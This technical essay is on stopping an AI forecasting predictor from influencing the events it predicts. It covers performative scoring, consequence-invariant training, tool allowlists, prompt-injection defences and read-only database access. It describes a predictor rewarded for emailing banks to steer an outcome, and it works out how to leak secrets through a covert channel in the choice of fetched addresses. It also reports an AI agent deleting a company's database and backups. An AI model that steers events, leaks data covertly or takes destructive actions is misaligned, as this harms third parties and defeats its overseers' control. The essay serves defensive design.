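The improvement is identical, so training on the score alone would not favour the article. Pushing the chance down to 0.1 would improve the score as much as pushing it up. Training would favour whichever is easier, and frightening a bank is probably easier than rescuing a shipping company.

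Live training could turn this into a habit. Suppose that developers use GRPO, the method that reinforces runs which beat their group's average, and that eight runs tackle the Tarn question in January. By chance, one of them emails the banks. With the email in its context, that run answers 0.9, and its expected loss is 0.09. The other seven know nothing about the email and answer 0.5, so each of them loses 0.25 whatever happens. The group's average expected loss is

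(0.09 + 7 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.23

The run with the email beats this by 0.14. When the result comes in, the update will on average make such emails more likely, even if the model planned nothing.

### When the published answer changes the event

After a tool call has changed the odds, the predictor still does best by reporting them honestly, but this is no longer true when the answer itself changes the odds. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that the classical theory assumes the answer has no such effect. In 1956 John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

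Suppose Tarn's banks read the investor's forecast f, and the chance of a missed payment then becomes g = 0.1 + 0.8f. The expected Brier score is (f − g)² + g(1 − g).

| Published forecast | Chance of a missed payment | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 0.5, called a fixed point, stays accurate after the banks read it. In this example, it has the highest expected score of any forecast from 0 to 1, so a predictor trained to minimize the score would learn to predict default or payment with certainty.

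Banks rarely react so strongly, but weaker reactions can also shift the best-scoring report away from the fixed point. If each ten-point rise in the forecast adds one point to the chance of default, and the fixed point is 0.2, the best-scoring report is about 0.16. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring reports generally differ from what the forecaster believes. In their toy simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scoring rules whose best reports are arbitrarily close to fixed points. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple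 class of rules that deters it in a model where the client can audit the forecaster.

The investor could instead ask for two probabilities, one if the banks lend and one if they refuse. If the forecast affects Tarn only through the banks' decision, neither probability depends on the predictor's answer, so accurate answers exist. But the predictor may still score better by giving false ones, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. In their example, a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict falsely announces a terrible jam there. The drivers all take Route B, which is easier to predict, and nobody ever tests the forecast for Route A. One of their remedies is to estimate the p(1 − p) term and subtract it, so that only the forecaster's own error counts. That requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, but Tarn's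 March payment happens only once.

Bengio and colleagues keep the problem out of the predictor's training and give it to the scaffold, which looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(default | evidence, do(publish q))

Q is the predictor's estimate, and "do" means the scaffold sets the published number. The predictor therefore treats that number as a cause of later events and not as a clue about earlier ones. In the table, the solution is 0.5. If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. It can also withhold the answer if the predicted harm from publishing it is too great.

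### Consequence-invariant training

The scaffold's equation is useful only if the predictor has no incentive to influence the result. Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this with consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed predictions never influence which predictor the developers end up with. The rule covers the loss, the method of updating the model and the choice among saved versions. Developers who train five versions entirely on old data would still break the rule if they released the one with the best live record over the past month, because a version's predictions can improve its record by making events more predictable.

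Training may still penalize the predictor for wrongly answering "What will the banks do if they see a forecast of 0.9?", but not for how the banks would react to its own forecasts.

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) reduced this to two requirements. The AI must not have two-way interaction with the world during training, which rules out reinforcement learning on its real-world prediction errors. Training also must not optimize anticipated errors. Otherwise, a model could use its understanding of the world to find biased predictions that would lower its later errors, for instance by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

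There is also a mathematical version. Imagine relabelling the possible futures, leaving the past alone, in a way that preserves every prior probability. Write σ for the relabelling, and σQ for the predictor Q with its questions relabelled to match. A training loss J is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range turns out to be accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +5 without making an error, by making right steps likely below 5 and unlikely above it. A predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right cannot do this, because it must push in opposite directions at −3 and +3, while steering towards +5 requires a push to the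 right at both. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

They think it is unrealistic to expect such symmetry from a half-trained predictor, so they require it only of the training. They leave the exact relationship between the mathematical version and the plain rule to future work.

### Resolved questions and frozen archives

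The most practical way to avoid rewarding influence is to train on questions whose answers are already known. Chandak and colleagues also trained on such questions, but did so because waiting for events to happen makes training too slow.

A result from Ye and colleagues helps to show why this removes the reward. They trained their agent on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, using a frozen archive of dated news. For any question, let q be the best probability given everything in the archive up to the forecast date, h the best probability given only what the agent found, and p its answer. They prove that the agent's shortfall from an ideal forecaster is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the expected loss is therefore the average over questions of

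q(1 − q) + (q − h)² + (h − p)²

Better searching reduces the middle term, and honest, well-calibrated reporting reduces the last. The first term depends only on the questions and the archive, which no tool call can change. In the live example, the email worked by reducing the first term.

When a model trains on resolved questions, the outcomes are already fixed, so its queries cannot change them. Using a frozen archive fixes what each search returns and prevents queries from reaching anyone outside. Afifi and colleagues used resolved questions but searched the live web, so their model's queries still went to outside services during training.

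Live search also creates a different unwanted reward, for finding pages that reveal the outcome. Afifi and colleagues try to block such pages with a list of forbidden sites, a date filter and a language model that judges each result. Chandak and colleagues avoid search engines because publishers update old articles and later events can affect search rankings. Ye and colleagues assume in their proof that no such leaks occur.

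"Resolved" has to mean resolved before the run, because the predictor's tool calls can influence an outcome that is settled between the run and the grading. Suppose a deployed predictor emails the banks in January, and in April its developers use the log of that run as training data. The outcome is known by then, but the email helped to cause it, and a good score would reinforce the email just as live training would. Bengio and colleagues allow later events into the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary observations. The developers can therefore teach the next predictor that Tarn defaulted, but they should not use the default to grade the January tool calls.

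Afifi and Ye's agents fall between the cases that Bengio and colleagues discuss. They learn on-policy, from their own searches, but receive no feedback from any effect on the world. The published safety theorem does not cover this combination.

### How a trained searcher behaves after deployment

Training on a frozen archive neither rewards nor punishes attempts to influence events. If a model tries to email a bank, the call fails and the model loses at most one turn. A model that looks only for evidence could behave the same way in the archive, and get the same scores, as one that would make events more predictable whenever it had the chance. The difference would appear only after deployment, when the calls begin to reach people.

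Training can also change behaviour that the model did not practise. Ye and colleagues tested a model trained with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the documents, so the model does not practise searching. When later given search tools, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the same model without that training. Fewer calls are desirable here, but the training was not designed to reduce them.

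Bengio and colleagues recognize that a predictor could develop goals which its training never rewarded. Their answer is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They sort untrained predictors by loss and find the share of dangerous ones at each level. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply them by. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor has to make 10,000 particular errors, and if one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, the share that makes them all is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal towards the dangerous predictors. But they accept that nobody can compute either number in practice, and that experiments could refute a small R but not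 confirm it.

This argument gives little reassurance about a careless tool call. It is meant for harms that require many errors, but a single email could lose Tarn its loan. If only one error is needed, the same one-in-a-hundred figure gives a share of 0.01. The argument also applies to a predictor that doesn't start from a pretrained language model. All three forecasting systems described here started from one, so they may have kept habits from human writing or from earlier training.

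How much this matters depends on which component chooses the tool calls. If a fixed rule chooses them, the predictor's habits can affect the world only through its answer. If a separate component chooses them, it may have bad habits of its own, but the operator can replace it without retraining the predictor. If one model both chooses the calls and makes the predictions, the operator cannot remove a bad search habit without also changing the predictor. A good record on archived questions is weak evidence that the model has no such habit.

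## Choosing the tools and addresses on a fixed allowlist

Because training cannot rule out a bad search habit, an operator needs limits that work whatever the predictor has learned. The simplest is a fixed allowlist that the scaffold enforces. (Capabilities are an alternative to keeping a list.) Drawing up an allowlist takes five steps:

1. List every tool the system can call, including any that come with the software by default.
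2. Classify each tool by what a call to it changes.
3. Admit only the classes that the task needs. For forecasting, these are tools that calculate or look things up.
4. Fix the arguments and destinations that each admitted tool may use.
5. Refuse everything else, and record the refusals.

Most of the difficulty lies in classifying the tools and fixing their arguments.

### Four classes of effect

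Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and a simulated online shop in which every tool has one of four labels:

- A pure tool computes its result from its arguments alone, such as the date of "next Friday".
- A read tool looks at stored information without changing it.
- A write tool changes something in a way that somebody can correct later, such as the time of a meeting.
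- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back. It deletes data, reaches people or moves money.

Whether a call counts as write or destructive depends on its consequences, not its mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. This classification suits a predictor well, since an email to Tarn's banks would delete nothing but could still lead Tarn to lose its loan.

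Each tool also has a footprint, a pattern that specifies what a call reads and writes. The call's arguments fill in the pattern. If an argument is still unknown when somebody checks the call, the footprint covers every value the argument could take. A filings tool with an open "company" argument therefore has every company's filings in its footprint, which is a good reason to fix the argument to Tarn.

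Suppose the investor's system also came with an email tool and a tool for adding notes to the investor's own file on Tarn. The classification might look like this:

| Tool | What a call changes | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings lookup | Nothing in the filings, but the access log grows | Read | Admit for Tarn only |
| Python environment | Nothing outside its sandbox | Pure | Admit without a network |
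| Web search | Nothing the predictor asks for, but a search company receives the query | Read | Admit one service |
| Page fetch | Nothing the predictor asks for, but a publisher receives the request | Read | Admit listed addresses |
| Note in the investor's file | Adds text that the investor can correct | Write | Refuse |
| Email | Reaches people | Destructive | Refuse |

The investor's "web search" is two tools that send information to different people, so they need separate entries. The filings lookup doesn't quite fit its label because of the access log. It is still reasonable to admit it, but its footprint should include the log. The Python environment is pure only because of where it runs. With a network connection, it could send an email and would belong in the destructive class.

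The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but under its specification these marks are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found such marks widespread but too coarse to show what a call does. An operator can use these marks as a first guess.

Training a model to respect the classes is no substitute for an allowlist. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on office tasks in which it had to ask before any destructive call. The original model made 94 such calls without asking in 498 test tasks, and the first fine-tuned version made none. In the online shop, however, where the tools were new to the model, the original made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while two fine-tuned versions made 37 and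 24. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions reduced the 24 only to 19. Larger models may generalize better, but a scaffold that blocks the payment tool works however well the model generalizes.

### What "safe" means for a web request

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request web pages, gives every request a method. GET asks for a copy of a page, POST submits data for the server to process, and DELETE asks the server to remove something. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (2022), defines GET and three other methods as "safe", so a scaffold that permits only GET looks like a read-only web tool.

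In the standard, however, a method is "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server, and the server may still make one. Most servers log every request, for example, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Logging counts as safe even if the log fills the disk and the server crashes. Under the standard, the client is not accountable for these effects because it did not ask for them.

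That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, and it lets search companies crawl the web without fear of causing harm. But an operator who wants to prevent effects needs to know what a request will do, regardless of who is accountable for it. Suppose a data vendor notifies companies whenever somebody opens their credit reports. Opening Tarn's report would count as a safe request, but Tarn's finance director would be notified within minutes.

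Some servers also break the rule that GET requests should only read data. Web-based editing software commonly puts the action into the address, as in "page?do=delete", and a GET request for that address may delete the page. RFC 9110 requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods such as GET. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, points out that the web server software cannot enforce this, because it depends on the application running on the server. A predictor's operator usually controls neither the server software nor the application.

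The "safe" label also doesn't limit how much data a request sends. The address in a GET request can contain data, and RFC 9110 notes that POST may be better for sensitive form entries because it keeps them out of the address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which writes these standards, adds a safe method whose requests carry content separate from the address. A scaffold that allowed all safe methods would allow this one too. Blocking POST and DELETE is still worthwhile because it removes many ordinary ways of changing things, but the allowlist must also restrict addresses.

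### Deriving labels from tool descriptions

An operator with hundreds of tools may want software to do the classifying. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, use a mechanical rule. Like CaMeL, their system defends agents against text that carries an attacker's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. To classify a tool, CapLite looks at the first verb in the tool's name and the first verb in its description:

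- If both are among 14 read verbs, such as "get", "search" and "list", the tool is read-only.
- If either is an effect verb, such as "send", "create" or "pay", it is a write tool.
- In all other cases the tool is unclassified, and CapLite refuses to call it.

Suppose the investor's tools are named get_filing, search_web, send_email and run_python, and each description begins with the same verb as the name. The rule would label the first two read-only and the email tool a write tool. It would block run_python, because "run" is on neither list, until somebody classified it by hand. That mistake would be inconvenient. The rule would make a worse mistake with a tool named get_loan_quote, described as "Get a loan quote for a company". It would label the tool read-only, even though the tool works by sending the company's name to several banks.

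Xu and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. In their audit, the rule matched a language model's labels for all 74 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. They also checked the classification by hand. This is encouraging for plainly named tools, but an operator can infer little from it about a vendor's product with a misleading name.

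CapLite also restricts the arguments passed to tools. It treats a web address as an effect even in a read-only tool, because the web request can carry data to whoever runs that address. If an argument's name contains a word such as "url" or "link", CapLite permits the call only when the user's request contains that exact address.

Xu and colleagues tested this precaution in 168 runs in which planted text told the agent to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool. Undefended agents complied in 85 runs. A defence called IPIGuard let 69 of the attacks through, and another, Progent, let through 21. Both permit read-only tools as a class, which probably explains much of their failure. Two other defences, CapLite and CaMeL, blocked all 168.

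Progent also has the agent's own model write a list of permissions for each request. Across 15 open models, 676 of 13,935 attacks got past these lists. The lists also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack from 59.4% to 43.8%. A list written by the model can therefore permit harmful actions and block legitimate ones, which is a good argument for fixing the list in advance.

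### A published list of commands

*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a complete allowlist for a task close to forecasting. Volunteers propose additions to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. An agent examines one proposal and estimates whether the maintainers accepted it in that form. The agent can search a copy of the library but is not supposed to change the copy or use the internet.

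For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the list contains 22 programs, which fall into six groups by their main use:

| Main use | Programs |
|---|---|
| Showing what a file contains | cat, head, tail |
| Searching for text or files | rg, grep, find |
| Listing files and working out where they are | ls, stat, pwd, realpath, dirname |
| Selecting, rearranging or counting text | wc, tr, sort, cut, sed, awk |
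| Starting other programs | xargs, sh, bash, env |
| Identifying the operating system | uname |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets the same programs except bash, env, sh and uname. It also gets its own tools for opening files and finding them by name. Neither list includes Python, the download programs curl and wget, or git, which shows a project's history. Each proposal gets a new session, so the agent carries nothing over from the last one.

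Xie and colleagues restrict Codex through its environment rather than relying on instructions to the model. They clear the settings that Codex would inherit from the computer and point its command search path at a temporary folder that contains only the 22 programs. This keeps other software on the machine from becoming a tool by accident.

Reading git's history changes nothing, but they exclude it because it could reveal the outcome, as a live search about a past event could.

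An agent limited to the programs on the list can still change files, because sed can edit them, find can delete them, and awk and xargs can start other programs. For Codex, a read-only sandbox blocks any write that gets past the list. The published command for Claude Code has no sandbox setting, and it includes the option "dangerously-skip-permissions", which, judging by its name, could switch off the checks that enforce an allowlist. Anyone who copies the command should first test that Claude Code refuses a program that is not on the list.

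### Rules for web addresses

An operator can list 22 programs, but not every page that might be useful for a forecast. The operator could instead list trusted sites, such as Tarn's own website and a few newspapers, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two objections to this. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that begins on a trusted site can end on an attacker's server. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

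OpenAI instead checks the exact address. An independent web crawler, without access to any user's conversations or accounts, records public addresses in an index. An agent may load an address automatically only if the index contains it. OpenAI reasons that an address that became public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the same mechanism covers page visits in its Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

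Anthropic uses a different test, described in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026). Claude's fetching tool may open only exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. A researcher found a gap in how Anthropic applied this rule, and Anthropic has since closed it.

The three rules would treat the trade-press article about Tarn's loan differently. CapLite would refuse to open it because the investor's question does not contain the article's address. Anthropic's rule would allow it because the search returned it. OpenAI's rule would allow it only once the crawler had found it, so an article from the same morning might be unavailable. Forecasters often need the newest articles most, which makes the search-based rule attractive for forecasting.

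None of these rules checks what the publisher's server does when the request arrives. OpenAI states that its guarantee covers only quiet leaks of a user's data through the address itself, not whether a page's content is trustworthy. OpenAI's warnings also need someone to answer them, and a predictor that makes 400 calls per forecast will usually run unattended, so its scaffold should treat a warning as a refusal.

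### How much a choice of address can carry

Even if every permitted address is harmless, the choice among them can carry a message. One fetch from a list of N addresses can convey up to log₂ N bits, so k fetches can convey up to

k × log₂ N bits

A list of 1,024 addresses allows 10 bits per fetch, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty fetches can therefore carry up to 200 bits.

This figure assumes that an observer sees every fetch in order. If the observer learns only which 20 different pages the predictor opened, the maximum falls to about 139 bits. A publisher that owns a few of the pages sees even less. But the formula leaves out timing, and a program could also send information by varying the delay between fetches.

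At the usual eight bits per character, 200 bits is 25 characters of text, but valuable facts can be short. If the predictor has read a confidential loan offer to Tarn, for example, it could encode the amount in ten bits, in whole millions up to $1,024 million. Six more bits would give the interest rate in quarter-points up to 16%, and four would give the repayment year out of 16 possibilities, for a total of 20 bits, or two fetches. The predictor would have to use a code that somebody else knew, so an ordinary forecast is unlikely to leak anything this way. The bound is useful because it holds even for a predictor that is trying to leak.

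Limiting the number of fetches can help more than shortening the list. Cutting the list from 1,024 addresses to 32 reduces the total from 200 bits to 100, while keeping all 1,024 but permitting only 5 fetches reduces it to 50. The number of bits per fetch grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so an index of a billion public addresses allows about 30 bits per fetch, only three times as many as the list of 1,024.

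Search queries can carry far more information if the predictor writes them freely. With 26 letters and a space, each character can carry about 4.75 bits, so a single 42-character query can carry as much as all twenty fetches. Anthropic's rule limits what publishers receive, but the search company still gets the query. An operator could limit each query to 4 bits by requiring it to consist of "Tarn Shipping" and one of 16 fixed phrases. The predictor could then repeat its successful search only if somebody had thought to include "new credit line" among the phrases. Queries can also reveal information without any secret code, which was one concern in the debate over WebGPT, an early web-browsing model from OpenAI.

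### Signs that a list is wrong

An allowlist that is too broad rarely produces an error message, so the operator has to check the log for signs of the problem. One is a request to an address that neither the investor nor a search supplied. Another is a tool that no forecast uses, which adds risk but no information.

Operators can catch some mislabelled tools by testing them. Kovalenko and Redchych replay each run's calls on a fresh copy of their simulated world and check whether anything changed that the task did not require. In a tenth of the office tasks, the original Qwen3-4B had changed something unrelated. An operator could similarly call every supposed read tool on a test copy of the filings database and compare the copy before and after. Any difference would prove the label wrong, but the test would miss tools like get_loan_quote, whose effects take place at the banks. For those tools,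 the operator has to read the code or question the vendor.

Allowlists that are too narrow leave tasks unfinished. Averaged over the 15 models, agents with CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. Most of that gap seems to come from poor planning, not refusals. Xu and colleagues examined 1,046 failures and attributed 43% to plans with missing or wrong write calls. Only 8% were mainly due to CapLite stopping to ask the user to confirm a value, and two failures were due to other refusals. Removing the component that checks calls raised completion on eight of the models by about six percentage points, from 25.6% to 31.2%, but 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded. Most of these models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger ones would probably plan better.

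The damage from a narrow allowlist is harder to notice with a predictor than with an agent. An agent that cannot book a hotel leaves the traveller without a room, but a predictor that cannot open the article about Tarn's loan still returns a probability. It might answer 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the operator could not tell from the number that a refusal caused the difference. The scaffold should therefore store its refusals with each forecast, so that the operator can see which addresses come up repeatedly.

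The operator should add entries only between runs. If the list could grow during a run, text that the predictor had just read could influence its permissions. Xu and colleagues tested a comparable change by letting CapLite's planner add write calls after seeing the results of earlier calls. No attacks had succeeded before the change, but 53 of 7,432 succeeded after it.

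## Giving read-only access to a database

The allowlist for the Tarn forecast admits the filings lookup as a read tool, but a label doesn't stop a tool from writing. Something between the predictor and the stored filings has to refuse the write. An operator can put that refusal in at least six places, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Where the limit sits | What it removes | What the operator has to trust |
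|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Some attempts to write | The model |
| Filter on query text | Writes in the forms its programmers anticipated | The filter's rules, and its reading of each query |
| Read-only transaction | Changes to ordinary tables while the transaction lasts | The connector that opens the transaction and keeps it open |
| Database role without write rights | Direct changes to data, whatever text arrives | The permission settings, and any functions that run with someone else's rights |
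| Replica | All changes to the replica's data, and most of the load on the main server | The functions on the replica, and its link to the main server |
| Offline snapshot behind a one-way transfer | Every effect of a query on the live database | The export program, the link, and the machine that holds the copy |

The details below come mostly from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database whose manual documents many of the gaps.

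### Instructions and filters

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the backups too, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the founder said that Cursor's built-in rules and the company's own project rules had failed at the same time. Both sets of rules were text for the same model to follow, so the second added little protection.

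More precise instructions don't solve the problem of bad writes. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested language models that received a database's rules for valid data as text and then wrote the updates themselves. The models added more checks, but their SQL (the language used to query most databases) also became more complicated and varied. Only one of 60 trials used PostgreSQL's general method for keeping simultaneous updates from breaking the rules. The paper concludes that the database is the last point that can stop a bad write with certainty.

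A filter sits a little closer to the database. It belongs to the connector, the program that passes a model's queries on, and it rejects queries that look like writes. Several such filters failed in 2025 and 2026. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published a notice, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025), about a connector that did not properly enforce its read-only mode. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed software flaws.) Amazon's cloud business, AWS, then published four notices about its own connectors in five weeks:

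- The read-only mode in AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) overlooked some operations that can write.
- The flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) was an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.
- Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that crafted text could get past the same connector's check and run operating-system commands on the database's host.
- After a flaw in its MySQL connector, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) described the read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

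These filters are hard to get right because a list of forbidden statements has to cover every way the database's language can cause a side effect, and such languages are large. The filter also has to interpret each query exactly as the database will, because the database runs the query according to its own interpretation.

An operator can avoid both problems by not accepting free-form queries. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) recommends offering the model a set of named operations, each with SQL that people have reviewed. For Tarn, one operation might be "latest quarterly report". Planted text could then change which operation the predictor calls, but not the operation's SQL. The paper also advises keeping a fallback for requests that the operations don't cover. For a predictor, that fallback needs one of the stronger limits.

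### What a read-only transaction permits

A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all, and an operator can declare one read-only. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the database then blocks commands that add, change or delete rows in ordinary tables, and commands that create, alter or drop tables. It still allows changes to rows in temporary tables. The manual calls this a "high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk".

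PostgreSQL defines read-only at a high level, by types of command, so the database can still write to disk. For example, a large sort can spill into temporary files, and reading a row can cause the database to record that the transaction which wrote the row has finished. Neither changes the filings, so the guarantee about the data still holds.

The NOTIFY feature is a more serious exception because a read-only transaction can use it to send a message to other programs connected to the same database. If one of those programs responds to messages by emailing subscribers, a read-only transaction can trigger those emails.

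In *our checks for read-only queries are not great*, a PostgreSQL mailing-list discussion from January 2020, one of the database's developers regretted that they had not agreed on what a read-only transaction means.

A read-only setting can also be easy to override. A database session may be read-only by default, but SET TRANSACTION can change that for any single transaction. The PostgreSQL settings guide *default_transaction_read_only*, from postgresqlco.nf, recommends the default mainly for preventing one's own accidents and says it is not really a security setting.

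Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL ran every query inside a read-only transaction, but Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a query could end that transaction and then change data. Anthropic had deprecated the connector by July 2025, yet people were still downloading the flawed package 21,000 times a week in August. Systems should not send untrusted text over the same channel as the commands that restrict it.

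*SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that translates questions in ordinary language into SQL and sets its database connection to read-only. The paper calls this setting a hard boundary. It is stronger than an instruction in a prompt, but it still depends on the connector keeping control of the session.

### A role with nothing but read rights

A role is a database account with its own permissions. After the flaw that exposed the operating system, AWS recommended giving the connector a dedicated role as the strongest control. To read data, the role needs only permission to connect, use the relevant part of the database, and select rows. The database checks these permissions for every SQL statement, so a mistake in the filter no longer gives write access. A role limited in this way would also have blocked the flaw, which worked only when the connector's role was a superuser or had a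 special right to run programs on the server.

The predictor should not share this role with anyone. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that many organizations give all their employees one access token for a connector, so the log records every action under the same identity. With shared credentials, an auditor could not tell the predictor's queries from an employee's.

A role without write rights can still cause writes through functions, which are small programs stored in the database that queries can call. According to documentation from Cockroach Labs, which makes a database similar to PostgreSQL, functions with the "SECURITY DEFINER" option run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. Suppose the filings vendor has written such a function to return a report and add one to a public count of the report's readers. The predictor's role could not edit the count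 directly, but calling the function would change it.

By default, PostgreSQL lets every role execute new functions and create temporary tables. *checking your privileges* (2024) shows that revoking such a right from a single role has no effect, because the role still holds it through PUBLIC, the group that contains every role. To restrict the predictor's role, the operator has to revoke the right from PUBLIC and then grant it back to the roles that need it.

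Read-only transactions and restricted roles work well together. A read-only transaction would stop the vendor's function from updating the count, and a restricted role still prevents direct writes if a query escapes the transaction. Neither stops a query from changing its session settings. Datadog found that when several users share a connection, one user's query can leave behind a setting that makes the next user's queries fail. Opening a new connection for every call prevents this.

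### What a replica still shares with the main server

A replica is a second server that continually copies changes from the main one. In PostgreSQL, a hot standby is a replica that answers queries. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* states that every connection to it is read-only and that no session can change this. Sessions cannot even create temporary tables or use the NOTIFY command. Slow queries also use the replica's processor instead of the main server's.

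The manual nonetheless warns that "no part of the database is truly read-only" in this mode. The replica writes temporary files and keeps usage statistics. Functions can still write to remote databases or act outside the database, so an operator has to check them here too.

Queries on a replica can also affect other people. PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows until no query needs them. The main server normally ignores the replica's queries when it cleans up, so it may remove rows that one of them is still using. The operator has three options, each with a side effect:

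- The replica can tell the main server which rows to keep, but the main server's tables then take up more disk space.
- The replica can postpone the clean-up and every later change, which leaves its other users with out-of-date data.
- The replica can cancel the predictor's query.

If the main server fails, the operator may promote the replica to replace it. The replica then accepts writes, and existing sessions stay connected, so the predictor still needs a role without write permission.

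### An offline snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a database as it stood at one moment. By default, each statement in PostgreSQL reads the rows committed before that statement began, so a long export could combine Tarn's original cash figure with a debt figure that somebody corrected ten minutes later. A stricter mode prevents this by making every statement in a transaction read from the same state, and several transactions can share that state to speed up the copying.

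The operator then moves the copy to a separate machine across a one-way link. One such link, a data diode, has an optical transmitter on the sending side and only a receiver on the other. The predictor cannot reach the live database through this link, even if it has complete control of the copy. The sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact, so the receiving machine has to verify it with a checksum.

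The export also reads the live database, so its timing can reveal information to the vendor. If it runs at 2 a.m. every Sunday and always copies everything, the vendor sees the same activity whatever the predictor is working on, as noninterference requires. If the operator instead orders a new copy whenever an investor asks about Tarn, the vendor can learn when those questions arrive.

The machine needs an output path for the forecast. The operator can reserve that path for the scaffold and let it carry only a probability. A weekly copy of the database can be up to seven days out of date, which may make forecasts somewhat less accurate.

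### What reading changes inside a database

A snapshot is worth this trouble because even a plain read can affect a live database, for example by locking a table. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* explains that a plain SELECT places the weakest kind of lock on a table and normally holds it until the transaction ends. The lock doesn't stop anyone from reading or editing rows, but it does stop the vendor from deleting the table or making certain changes to its structure. If the predictor reads Tarn's report and leaves the transaction open during its next 399 tool calls, the vendor has to wait to do that maintenance.

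A query can also call functions that take advisory locks, whose meaning each application defines. Some of these locks persist after the database cancels the transaction that took them. All locks share one pool of memory, and if it runs out, the server may be unable to grant locks to anyone.

Reads also leave traces in the database's statistics. In *pgstat*, Freund describes a change to PostgreSQL that records when a query last scanned each table. The change is meant to help administrators find unused indexes, but anyone who can see the recorded time also learns when someone last read the table.

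| Effect of a read | On the live database | On an offline snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | Some maintenance has to wait | Removed for other users |
| Load | Other people's queries slow down | Removed for other users |
| Caches | The next query may run faster or slower | Removed for other users, but may last until the predictor's next run |
| Statistics | The time of the last scan changes | Visible only to the operator, but may last until the next run |
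| Logs | The vendor's log gains a line | The log stays with the operator |
| Billing | Some services charge by the data each query scans | No vendor charge per query, but buying the copy still leaves a record |
| Functions | They may write data or contact other servers | Remote effects removed only if the machine has no other network connection |

One run could leave a message for a later one through the database's caches and statistics, as in Lampson's examples. The operator can prevent this by discarding the snapshot after each forecast and restoring a new one from the original file on a clean server. A separate problem is that people with access to a vendor's logs could read the system's queries. Using a snapshot avoids this for database queries but not for web searches.

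### Limiting what the predictor can read

A read-only account may still have access to every row, including confidential loan offers to other companies, which the predictor could then leak through a web search.

The usual tool is a view, a stored query that looks like a table to its users. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains that the database normally checks access to the underlying table against the rights of the view's owner. The predictor's role can therefore read a view of Tarn's filings without any rights to the full table. Views reliably hide columns, but they reliably hide rows only if the operator turns on the "security_barrier" option, which is off by default because it can make queries much slower.

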